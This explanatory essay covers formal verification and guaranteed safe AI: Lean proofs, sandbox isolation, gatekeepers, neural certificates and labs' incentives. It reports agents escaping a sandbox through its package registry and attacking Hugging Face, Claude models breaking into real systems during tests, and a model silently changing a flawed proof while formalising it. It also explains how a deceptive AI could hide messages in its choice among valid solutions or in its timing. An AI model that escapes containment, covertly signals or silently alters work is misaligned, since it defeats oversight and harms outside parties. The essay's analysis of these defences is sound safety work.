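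A chip may make an error while it checks a proof, but the check can be repeated on another machine. The hardware that runs a verified program is a bigger concern. Coopersmith (2026), in the mailing-list message *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, points out that formal proofs did not protect against Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that became public in 2018. Processors carried out some instructions ahead of time, which left traces that a malicious program could use to read secret data. The proofs' models of the processor did not include this behaviour.

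Checking a proof can also require more hardware than an outsider has. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could make no claims about its 13-million-line Fermat proof until he had seen it compile, and he could compile it only on the machine the company lent him.

A reviewer of a company's safety proof could be in the same position, and would need either money for computing or the company's help. De Moura says that current methods of rechecking proofs with external kernels do not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. Splitting a project into separate theorems would help. The 123-library study has 180 million lines for 239 theorems, an average of about 750,000 lines per theorem, so a reviewer who cares about only a few libraries should not need to check everything.

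### A true theorem with a different argument

Readers may assume that a Lean proof confirms the written paper that goes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it may confirm only the theorem. In one test, they took this true statement:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

GPT-6 Astra received an incorrect written proof, which factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asserted that neither factor could be negative. At $x=0$ this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model corrected the factorisation to $(x-1)^2(x+1)$ without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean's acceptance of this proof therefore gave no support to the written argument.

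This happens because people usually have the AI revise its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't check whether the proof follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper concerns a periodic function $F$ and an operator $N^{-1}$ that undoes differentiation in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the result using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$:

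$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

The closest Lean theorem is weaker. It needs $m+5$ derivatives because the two proofs sum different infinite series. The weaker bound was evidently enough for the final theorem, since Lean accepted the whole proof. A second example, a bound on the effect of pressure, differs in both formula and method.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They object that the written lemmas still need ordinary peer review. This matters to a mathematician who wants to use the stronger version of the lemma elsewhere, because Lean has not checked that version.

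They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it gives little indication of how often a good one would fail on ordinary requirements. An engineer can also usually ask the author what an ambiguous phrase means.

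The Lean proof for a controller that has to keep a tank from overflowing does not need to follow the engineers' reasoning, as long as it proves the right theorem. A mismatch between the two becomes a serious problem if a regulator relies on intermediate claims in the written report, such as how long a backup pump can take to start. Those claims need their own formal statements and proofs.

### Proof as a social process

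DeMillo and Lipton have a more basic objection. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, simplifying and using its proof, and that formal verification of programs could not replace this social process. They now apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 papers. In their view, people learn nothing from an unreadable proof except whether it was verified, and producing such proofs in bulk uses up the limited attention of those who could judge which results matter.

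They add that checking always leaves something to be taken on trust, because the reader must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They are wrong to include the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the proof regardless of how the model found it. They also predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the complete proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups contradict this.

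*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) better explains what remains of the 1979 argument. Accepting a proof is still a social process, but people now mostly trust the kernel's result and argue about whether the formal statement is the right one.

Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which took about 20 work-years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he defends formal proof because it checks every step down to the foundations. He cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation.

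Part of Hales's case concerns Lean's logic, a form of type theory. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner showing that ordinary set theory can be translated into a closely related type theory, and that a version of that type theory can be translated back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore imply one in that stronger set theory. This is a good reason to trust the logic, but it could not have prevented the July bug, which was a programming mistake.

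The disagreement is partly about what people want from a proof. A mathematician who hopes to learn a new technique gets little from millions of unreadable lines. A hospital that needs to know whether a pump can exceed its maximum dose may be satisfied with a reliable yes or no, provided someone has read and understood the statement that was proved. Engineers who change the pump's design would still want to understand why the proof works.

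### Why the same flaw costs more in safety work

A gap between a paper and its Lean code does little to weaken a demonstration of capability. The Lean proof of a corollary to Lech's conjecture is still evidence of what OpenAI's model can do. But a company that needs to know a controller is safe from every permitted starting level gains much less from a proof that covers only some of them, because an accident may start from one of the others.

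The kernel is a smaller concern in both cases. One false proof among hundreds would barely change an estimate of a model's ability, whereas a single false proof could put a dangerous controller into use. But several kernels, including two with proofs of their own, can now check the same Lean proof, and an accidental error is very unlikely to pass them all. A company that suspects its AI system of trying to deceive it has more reason to run every available check.

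Compilers and processors matter much more after deployment. A mathematical theorem remains true whatever happens to the computer that checked it, but a safety guarantee covers a running machine only if that machine behaves as the theorem assumes.

The largest difference is who reads the statement. Thousands of people know how Fermat's Last Theorem should be stated, and many would be keen to find a mistake in OpenAI's version of a famous problem. A company's specification for an insulin pump may be read by only a few employees with a deadline. AI can help them translate requirements into formal specifications, but *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), which presents a system for checking such translations, warns against using the system's output in medical devices, autonomous systems or safety documentation unless an independent expert in formal methods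 has reviewed it, even if it passes the system's own checks.

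## The distance from verified software to a guaranteed AI system

A guarantee about an AI system can cover the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox that confines it; the model's outputs, such as a program or plan that comes with its own proof; or the model's behaviour in the world. Today's proof tools can prove a great deal about the surrounding software, a fair amount about programs that a model writes, and very little about the model's behaviour.

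### The software around a model

AI companies test risky abilities inside sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be isolated from outside systems. In 2026, several sandboxes turned out not to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

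OpenAI's sandbox failed differently. OpenAI had tested it, but agents combined several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, recount that the agents escaped in July 2026 through the sandbox's package registry, a service with limited internet access for fetching software. About 700 agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and collected login credentials.

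A proof could exclude many misconfigurations. A sandbox's network settings amount to a finite list of machines and permitted connections. An automatic tool can start with the machine that runs the model, add every machine it can contact, then every machine those can contact, and continue until the list stops growing. The requirement is that the list contains no outside address:

$$\text{reachable}(\text{test machine}) \cap \text{internet} = \varnothing$$

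If one of the settings opens a route to the internet, this statement is false, and the failed proof shows the route. But the tool only knows about the machines and behaviour that engineers have described to it, so other errors could survive a valid proof:

| Error | Could a proof exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A firewall rule allows a connection to the internet | Yes, if the proof covers the settings in use |
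| Agents can trick the registry into contacting other servers | Yes, if the proof covers the registry's real code, but not if it covers only a description of the registry's purpose |
| Someone deploys different settings from the ones in the proof | Only with a further check that compares them |
| Engineers forget to list a machine | No |
| The model keeps attacking despite evidence that its target is real | No, because this concerns the model's own behaviour |

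OpenAI's registry shows why the description matters. According to Kang and Kim, the tests treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof based on that description would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped. Trying to prove that the registry's actual code contacts only approved addresses could have exposed the problem, because the attempt would have failed.

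This kind of work is close to what the 123-library study did for ordinary programs. As with the water tank monitor, nobody has to understand the AI model inside.

### Code and plans that arrive with proofs

A model inside a perfect sandbox is useless unless some of its output can leave. One way to release that output safely is to require a proof with it. A co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal describes this arrangement in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model can run any computation, but it must deliver both a solution and a proof that the solution meets the specification. A small program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and releases only verified solutions.

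The labs' provers help most directly when the solution is code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires that both programs do the same thing and that the new one be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. The old program supplies much of the specification, and the world model only has to describe which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do.

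A guarantee about a plan for a physical system also depends on an accurate model of that system. *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 account of the ARIA programme by its director, Ammann, describes planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees that a computer can check against a formal model. For a power grid, the guarantee might be a proof that no line carries more than its limit under the proposed schedule. If ice has brought down a line that the model still includes, the proof remains valid but the schedule may overload the other lines.

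A deceptive AI system could also use a correct solution to smuggle something out. If many solutions meet the specification, its choice among them can carry a hidden message. With $k$ acceptable solutions and the option to refuse, the choice can carry at most

$$\log_2(k+1)\ \text{bits}$$

With 1,023 acceptable plans, the AI system's answer can carry 10 bits of information, and with only one it can carry a single bit. Ammann therefore proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, or at least a limit on how much information the choice can contain. A designer could ensure uniqueness by asking for the cheapest plan, with a rule for breaking ties, but someone has to prove that no cheaper plan exists. A commenter adds that the time the AI system takes to answer, or the energy it uses, could also carry a message.

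### Why a neural network has no natural specification

Programmers can usually describe what an ordinary program should do, even if imprecisely, but they often train a neural network because they can't write such a description. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers collect labelled pictures and let training find a rule. They have no document like the zlib standard to check that rule against, and the labelled pictures don't determine the correct label for a new picture.

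Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. If harm means bad consequences, the specification needs a very detailed world model, because the same advice may help one person and hurt another. If the rule instead forbids advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, checking it requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of the network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure, such as the number of complaints, might track harm in normal use but no longer track it once the system works to reduce complaints.

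It can be easier to specify the whole machine than its neural network alone. A self-driving car should not hit anyone, and engineers can express that in terms of positions and speeds without defining what a pedestrian looks like. But to prove that the car meets this requirement, they have to assume something about how often the network misses a pedestrian, and that assumption becomes part of the world model.

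What people can state about a network on its own is usually modest. A common property is local robustness, which says that small changes to a given input $x$ do not change the network's answer:

$$\forall x':\ \|x' - x\| \le \delta \;\rightarrow\; \text{answer}(x') = \text{answer}(x)$$

A network can satisfy this condition and still be wrong, for example by classifying a lorry as a bird however the picture changes within $\delta$.

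One simple way to prove robustness is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and that range becomes an input to the next layer. If the final ranges allow only one answer, the proof is complete.

The ranges tend to grow too wide. If two neurons always carry the same value between 0 and 1, and a later neuron subtracts one value from the other, the true result is 0. The method does not record that the values are equal, so it returns a range from −1 to 1. More elaborate methods track such relationships, but the proposal's co-author doubts that they will be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

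*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does apply proofs to pretrained transformers, but these proofs are narrower and concern where parts of the network direct their attention when the input changes slightly. In one example, two parts perform a pattern-copying task perfectly, and a developer wants to remove one. A standard measure of influence suggests removing the part that tracks the repeated token, which makes the network less accurate under attack. The proof shows the mistake before the part is removed. Like other robustness results, it covers only inputs close to one that someone has already chosen.

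### What people have proved about small networks

A proof about all inputs is possible if the network is small enough and the task has an exact definition. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs:

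$$\mathbb{E}[\text{answer is correct}] \ge b$$

A computer can try all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, and so measure the exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. But adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the work by at least 64, and the method is infeasible for a language model that reads thousands of words.

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks find the largest number. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest of the four gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attended to. Because these steps are largely separate, one proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one, and one other. The proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

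| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs guarantee much lower accuracy, although the networks themselves are just as accurate. Gross and colleagues trace the loss to small irregularities in the networks that fit no explanation. These mostly have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing towards the wrong answer, and that allowance grows with each part of the network.

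These theorems are about trained networks, but they are a long way from safety guarantees for frontier models. Each network has one layer and, from its published dimensions, about 8,300 parameters. Safe behaviour also has no one-line definition like the task's. Average accuracy is a weak safety requirement too, since a bound of 95.3% would allow every error to fall on the inputs where mistakes do the most damage.

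Later work has extended the method to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and more general operations from group theory. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle for larger models is that people have written the proofs by hand. It explores whether a crosscoder, a second network trained to break the first one's activity into simpler features, could supply the structure for a proof. The labs' provers might remove some of the manual work, but they can't give a network regular structure that it lacks. The method may be more useful for studying how networks work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats it as a way to judge an explanation of a network, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound from a short proof.

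Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI tries only to check the outputs of large networks, not to prove things about the networks themselves.

### Certificates that are cheap to check

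If a machine follows known equations, researchers have a way to prove that it stays safe without having to explain the neural network inside it. The proof relies on a certificate, a mathematical function that is hard to find but much easier to check.

Consider a car that approaches a wall. It is $d$ metres away and moving at $v$ metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by $a$ metres per second every second. The requirement that the car has not reached the wall is too weak to carry a proof from one moment to the next, because a car one metre away at full speed satisfies it and is about to crash. A better function compares the stopping distance with the distance left:

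$$B(d,v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} - d$$

At 20 metres per second with $a = 5$, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so $B$ is zero or less only if the wall is at least 40 metres away. The function proves safety if it meets three conditions:

1. $B \le 0$ in every permitted starting state.
2. $B > 0$ in every state where the car hits the wall while moving.
3. No step that the controller can take moves the car from $B \le 0$ to $B > 0$.

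By induction, a car that starts with $B \le 0$ never crashes. If the controller is a neural network, the third condition is that the network brakes in time from every safe state.

A person can find $B$ for this car, but probably not for a power grid with thousands of components. In a *neural certificate*, a second network proposes the function. A checker then looks for states that break a condition, and each one it finds becomes a new training example. As with a proof from an untrusted author, only the final check matters. Ammann calls neural certificates a promising approach for neural controllers. ARIA's programme aims to store them, along with the counterexamples to failed ones, alongside the models they concern.

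The method also works with chance. If the road is randomly slippery, the certificate can be a function $V \ge 0$ that is at least 1 in every crash state and, on average, never increases from one step to the next. The probability of ever crashing is then at most the starting value:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le V(\text{start})$$

The check must still cover every state, so it takes a lot of computation, though less than the search, and can be infeasible for large networks. Someone must also supply the equations of motion and define which states count as a crash. People can do this for cars and pumps, but nobody can write such equations for a conversation.

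### How the world model limits the guarantee

Once the result is a probability, it is possible to ask how much a better prover would improve it. Harm can occur either when the world model is right or when it is wrong, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm if the world model is right}) + P(\text{the world model is wrong})$$

Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a billion, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is wrong. These numbers are only illustrative. The total is

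$$0.000000001 + 0.01 = 0.010000001$$

Better theorem proving helps little once most of the remaining doubt is about the model. A prover that made the first term a thousand times smaller would leave the total at almost exactly 1%, while halving the chance of a wrong model would cut the total almost in half.

The bound is pessimistic, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If a monitor detects the mismatch and a fallback prevents harm in 19 cases out of 20, the second contribution drops from 1% to 0.05%. In this example, the monitor reduces the risk far more than any improvement in the proof could.

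Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes how engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof did not cover the physics of the landing or faults in the computer's hardware. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to Mars missions to computer and software failures. About half of Mars missions have failed, so on those figures perfect software would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

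The probability that the model is wrong has to come from observation and judgment, because no proof can establish it. A million miles of safe test driving is evidence about a car's failure rate, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that this evidence may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

They also consider how the doubt builds up. If the model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, the proved requirement holds through $n$ steps with probability at least

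$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million and one step per second, that is 99.6% for an hour, 91.7% for a day, and almost zero for a year. Dickson objects that guarantees may be possible only over short periods. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough if the system has a reliable backup. The car's neural controller could drive as long as a check of the next two steps shows that full braking would still prevent a crash, and the backup would apply the brakes if the check failed.

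Rechecking from fresh measurements prevents small errors from building up, but it doesn't correct a false assumption. If ice halves the braking force, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40, and the backup fails along with the controller.

Engineers can make the model less likely to be wrong by making its predictions less specific. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact. The same idea could apply to the water tank. If the sensor may be off by up to 2 litres, the controller can subtract 2 litres from the remaining capacity it calculates. A reading of 93 litres then permits an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, and a tank that actually holds 95 litres ends at exactly 100. The drawback is that the controller can no longer be sure of filling the tank to the top, and a model that allows for every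 conceivable fault might permit no inflow at all.

### What undecidability rules out

Two papers from November 2026 describe a different kind of limit, one that would remain even if the world model were perfect. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program will ever open a safe. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

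More generally, a program can run any other computation first and open the safe if that computation stops. Because no algorithm can solve the halting problem, no system of checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle also constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper whose certificates are always correct can never certify this program, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

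Kang and Kim show that a better AI system does not remove this limit. It can find proofs and attacks sooner, but a failed search looks the same whether no answer exists or the system has not yet found one. A failed search in mathematics wastes computing power, but in security, people may treat a failed search for attacks as evidence of safety and rely on it, as OpenAI relied on its tested sandbox.

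The fact that real computers are finite doesn't help much either. In principle, a tool could examine every state of a machine's memory, but just 300 bits have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. If programs have a time limit, a gatekeeper can run each one until the limit and see what happens, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for nearly the full time on some programs.

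Both papers also explain why this does not make guaranteed safe AI impossible. The halting problem rules out a single procedure that can decide, for every program, whether it is safe, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing a system from the start so that a proof of its safety exists before anyone deploys it.

A gatekeeper can also reject any program that comes without a proof. Similarly, Linux admits only those kernel extensions that its verifier can prove safe. This excludes some harmless programs, but it admits no unsafe ones if the checker and the specification are correct. The company then only needs enough useful programs to come with proofs.

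Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that the hard cases are rare among ordinary programs. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but a 128-step test missed none. An AI system trying to fool the gatekeeper would not write random programs, so longer tests would be poor protection against it and a proof would still be required.

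### The objections and the replies

The practical difficulty of describing the world is a bigger threat to guaranteed safe AI than the undecidability results are. Dickson argues that the most worrying AI threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely. Dickson writes that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a whole body of about 36 trillion cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

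Ammann answers that a useful check can be much coarser. It could reject a sequence if any of the virus's proteins might help it enter a human cell, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. This check is an easier problem, but it addresses only harm from viruses that enter cells, while Dickson also mentions other routes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks even the biology needed for such checks is far beyond current knowledge.

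The proposal's co-author more convincingly suggests letting a biosafety board approve a list of permitted DNA sequences. The proof would then only have to show that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. People would still decide what is safe, but the theorem would be about a machine, which engineers know much better how to model.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using over the internet. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. These could link a proof to a system only if people can trust the hardware. Ammann's 2026 account of the ARIA programme still lists the problem as open.

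Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs but not much with modelling until it was already dangerously capable. The prediction about proofs was right, but the one about modelling looks too pessimistic for software, since agents have written most of the specifications for projects such as the libsignal proofs, with human guidance. Those specifications describe processors and cryptography, however, so they are little evidence of whether AI can write a trustworthy model of an epidemic.

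Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only replaces one problem with another, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can examine them. That is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody wrote down. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, since an accurate model that exists only in a network's parameters is no use to people who need to read and check it.

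Part of the dispute is about the word "guaranteed". Dickson reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Ammann says it never promised complete safety and that a proven limit on the probability of failure also counts as a guarantee. One researcher working on the approach sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and concedes that this makes "guaranteed" a misnomer.

The most damaging criticism comes from a commenter who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted. The commenter writes that advocates cite closed, well-understood systems to argue that the proposal is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann accepts much of the premise, saying that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but is not a promising way to make chatbots safe. The hope is that many narrow applications would together protect critical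 infrastructure, and that a gatekeeper would let people use some of a dangerous system's abilities without interacting with it directly.

That leaves open how much useful work such a system could do. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable tasks powerful AI could still do if people used it only where they could verify its answers, and how anyone would prove that an AI system will not manipulate its users. One suggestion is to assume that a person cannot be manipulated with fewer than a certain number of bits and to limit the AI system's answers accordingly. The proposer admits that nobody knows the right number.

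## Whether labs use proof tools to show capability or to assure safety

A frontier lab can use its provers to verify its own sandboxes or to attempt another famous conjecture. Both jobs take the same models and chips, so the choice depends on what the lab expects to gain. Most projects have several motives, which outsiders have to infer from how the lab handles a proof before and after the proof checker's kernel accepts it.

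### Five questions to ask about a proof

1. *Who chose the statement?* For a demonstration, a lab wants a statement that is famous or hard. For assurance, it needs the statement that somebody relies on, which may be dull and usually comes from a customer, a standard or an engineer.
2. *Did outsiders review the formal version?* The people who wrote a specification may overlook the same case twice.
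3. *Does anyone maintain the proof?* A demonstration is complete on the day of the announcement. A guarantee about software lapses with the next update unless someone repairs the proof.
4. *Can others rerun it?* Someone who relies on a proof should be able to check it without the lab's help.
5. *Does a failed proof stop a release?* If a company would ship the product anyway, it is not relying on the proof.

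Five of the projects from earlier sections compare as follows:

| Project | Who chose the statement? | Outside review of the formal version | Upkeep | Can others rerun it? | Does a failed proof stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad | The contest's organisers | Judges accepted translation by hand and graded the solutions | None needed | Not the search, whose method stayed unpublished for over a year | No product involved |
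| OpenAI's 722 papers | Mathematicians, who had posed the problems | Only after release, when it exposed mismatches | OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days | Yes, where there is Lean code | No, most results came out without a complete Lean proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Mathematicians, centuries ago | Yes, it matches Mathlib's own statement | One move to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib | Yes, on a very large computer | No product involved |
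| 123 libraries | Authors of the fuzz tests, plus Anthropic and Theorem | Anthropic has invited it | Each new build needs a new proof | In part, as Anthropic publishes the files | No, the libraries' maintainers decide |
| Anneal | The programmer | Open to anyone who can read the source code | Easier, because the specification sits beside the code | Yes, with the code and the tool | Each team decides |

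The Fermat formalisation does well on most of these questions, but it is still a use of proof tools to show capability. Outside review and rerunning make a proof credible, which a good capability demonstration also needs. Whether a lab maintains the proof and uses it in release decisions reveals more about its purpose, because the lab has little reason to do either unless someone relies on the result.

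The 123-library study is a mixed case. OpenNET reports that the fuzz tests were converted to specifications automatically, which left little room to pick an easy property for each library. But the theorems cover particular builds, so without regular new proofs they amount to a very thorough audit of one version.

Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt is a useful comparison. Its engineers keep optimising it for particular processors, and according to Lean, the proofs adapt to the rewrites. Microsoft is also releasing the verified code with its specifications and proofs, starting with SHA-3, a standard for computing digital fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. Microsoft wrote neither standard, so it could not choose a convenient specification.

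### The reasons the labs give

The title of Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaProof describes an ability, "olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning". Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that AI proofs are often kept private because "there is now a lot of commercial interest". Secrecy about the search for a proof makes it harder for outsiders to build their own prover, but it does not make the proof less trustworthy.

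OpenAI named itself as the author of all 722 papers and reported that its models averaged three hours per result. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the company deliberately left its mathematicians anonymous to "show off the creative powers of the company's product". This is an outsider's inference, but the early release of unfinished formalisations is consistent with it.

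Anthropic gives both kinds of reason for the Fermat proof. Tianyi Peng, who ran the project, wanted "to test whether Claude could make progress" on the theorem. The company also hopes formalisation will "lighten the burden of evaluating new results". This is a form of assurance, but it protects journals and their referees from errors in mathematics. Anthropic adds that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new results, because the model checks its guesses against partial formal proofs.

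Anthropic gives security as the motive for the 123-library study, writing that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs". The study came from its Frontier Red Team, which investigates the dangerous things Claude can do. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote the study, had earlier co-written the paper on compact proofs about small transformers, so their work has moved from neural networks to ordinary software.

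Anneal is also meant to improve security. According to Lean, unsafe code causes about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, and programmers record the conditions that make such code safe only as comments in English. Anneal lets them write those conditions in Lean instead, inside the same comments. Google designed the tool for AI agents, and its coding system Antigravity has used Anneal to write unsafe Rust and prove the code sound.

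Google has applied the same reasoning to rules that AI agents write. *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces formal verification for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which companies use for rules such as who may open a file. In the announcement, Google asks "How do we trust AI-generated policies?" and warns that an agent may fit its policy too closely to the existing tests.

For example, a rule meant to admit only employees could pass every test by excluding just the outsiders who appear in the tests, but an attempt to prove that it admits only employees would fail. Requiring such a proof is a small version of the gatekeeper in guaranteed safe AI. It is practical here because a policy language is simple and the company already knows who works there.

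### Does any release depend on a proof?

The clearest sign that a lab uses proof tools to assure safety would be a rule that a product cannot ship until a kernel accepts a particular proof. A lab might state such a rule in a system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks, or in its safety framework, which sets conditions for deploying models. To be convincing, the rule would have to specify the theorem, the software version it covers and anyone who may overrule a failed proof check.

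None of the five projects is known to work this way. Anthropic came somewhat closer when Boris Cherny had Claude formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for modelling how a system's parts interact. The bugs fixed included race conditions, which appear only when parallel tasks run in a certain order. Anthropic was using formal methods on its own product, but finding bugs is different from refusing to ship without a proof.

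Responding to the excitement over Cherny's post, Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verification requires a property to verify. Cherny used only a couple of short prompts, so Claude presumably chose most of the properties itself. For a release rule, the company would have to choose the properties and commit to them in advance. VentureBeat reports that the start-up Theorem's method also found a bug at Anthropic that the lab's tests had missed.

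Anthropic did not rely on proofs in at least one major release decision that it has explained in some detail. Its *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) announced that the company would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected companies could use it for defence. Before releasing similar models more widely, Anthropic required better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky model. A theorem could not replace them because nobody knows how to define "dangerous output" precisely enough for a proof.

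One decision doesn't show what every lab does, and a system card or safety framework may contain a little-noticed proof requirement. But a lab with such a rule would have good reason to publicize it. The easiest place to start requiring proofs would be a sandbox's network settings.

### The choice as a division of computing power

Labs benefit from using proof tools to show capability. Proving a famous theorem makes headlines, attracts researchers and persuades customers that the model can reason. Proofs also give the lab a reliable training reward. The Leiden Declaration, a joint statement by mathematicians about AI, warns of a "strong commercial incentive" for technology companies to overstate what their products can do, The Next Web reports.

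Investors seem to value mathematical ability too. Axiom Math has raised $200 million, while VentureBeat reports a $6 million round for Theorem, which focuses on software. The comparison is imperfect because Axiom also sells verification and the companies are at different stages.

Using proof tools for assurance can also benefit labs commercially by preventing embarrassing incidents, improving their standing with regulators and supporting security products. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

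But much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the lab. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year. A 0.1% reduction would save $500 million a year, mostly for banks, hospitals and their customers. A company that verifies its own systems keeps more of the benefit. Amazon, which uses automatic solvers in its storage security controls, loses money directly when its cloud services fail.

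The choice can be written as a small economic model. Suppose a lab has $C$ units of computing power for proof tools and spends $a$ of them on assurance. Its own benefit is

$$U(a) = V(C-a) + s\,B(a)$$

Here $V$ is what capability use is worth to the lab, $B$ is what assurance is worth to everyone, and $s$ is the share of $B$ that the lab receives. The lab does best when the last unit of computing power earns it as much in one use as in the other:

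$$V'(C-a) = s\,B'(a)$$

The following numbers are invented. Let the lab have 100 units, let it receive a quarter of the benefit from assurance, and measure benefits in millions of dollars:

$$V(c) = 4\sqrt{c}, \qquad B(a) = 8\sqrt{a}, \qquad s = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The lab maximises $4\sqrt{100-a} + 2\sqrt{a}$, where $a$ is how many of its 100 units of computing power it uses for assurance. The square roots mean that four times the computing power gives only twice the benefit. The lab's best choice is to use 20 units for assurance. If it received the whole benefit of assurance, it would use 80.

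| Units spent on assurance | Benefit to the lab | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $44.7 million | $26.8 million |
| 80 | $35.8 million | $53.7 million |

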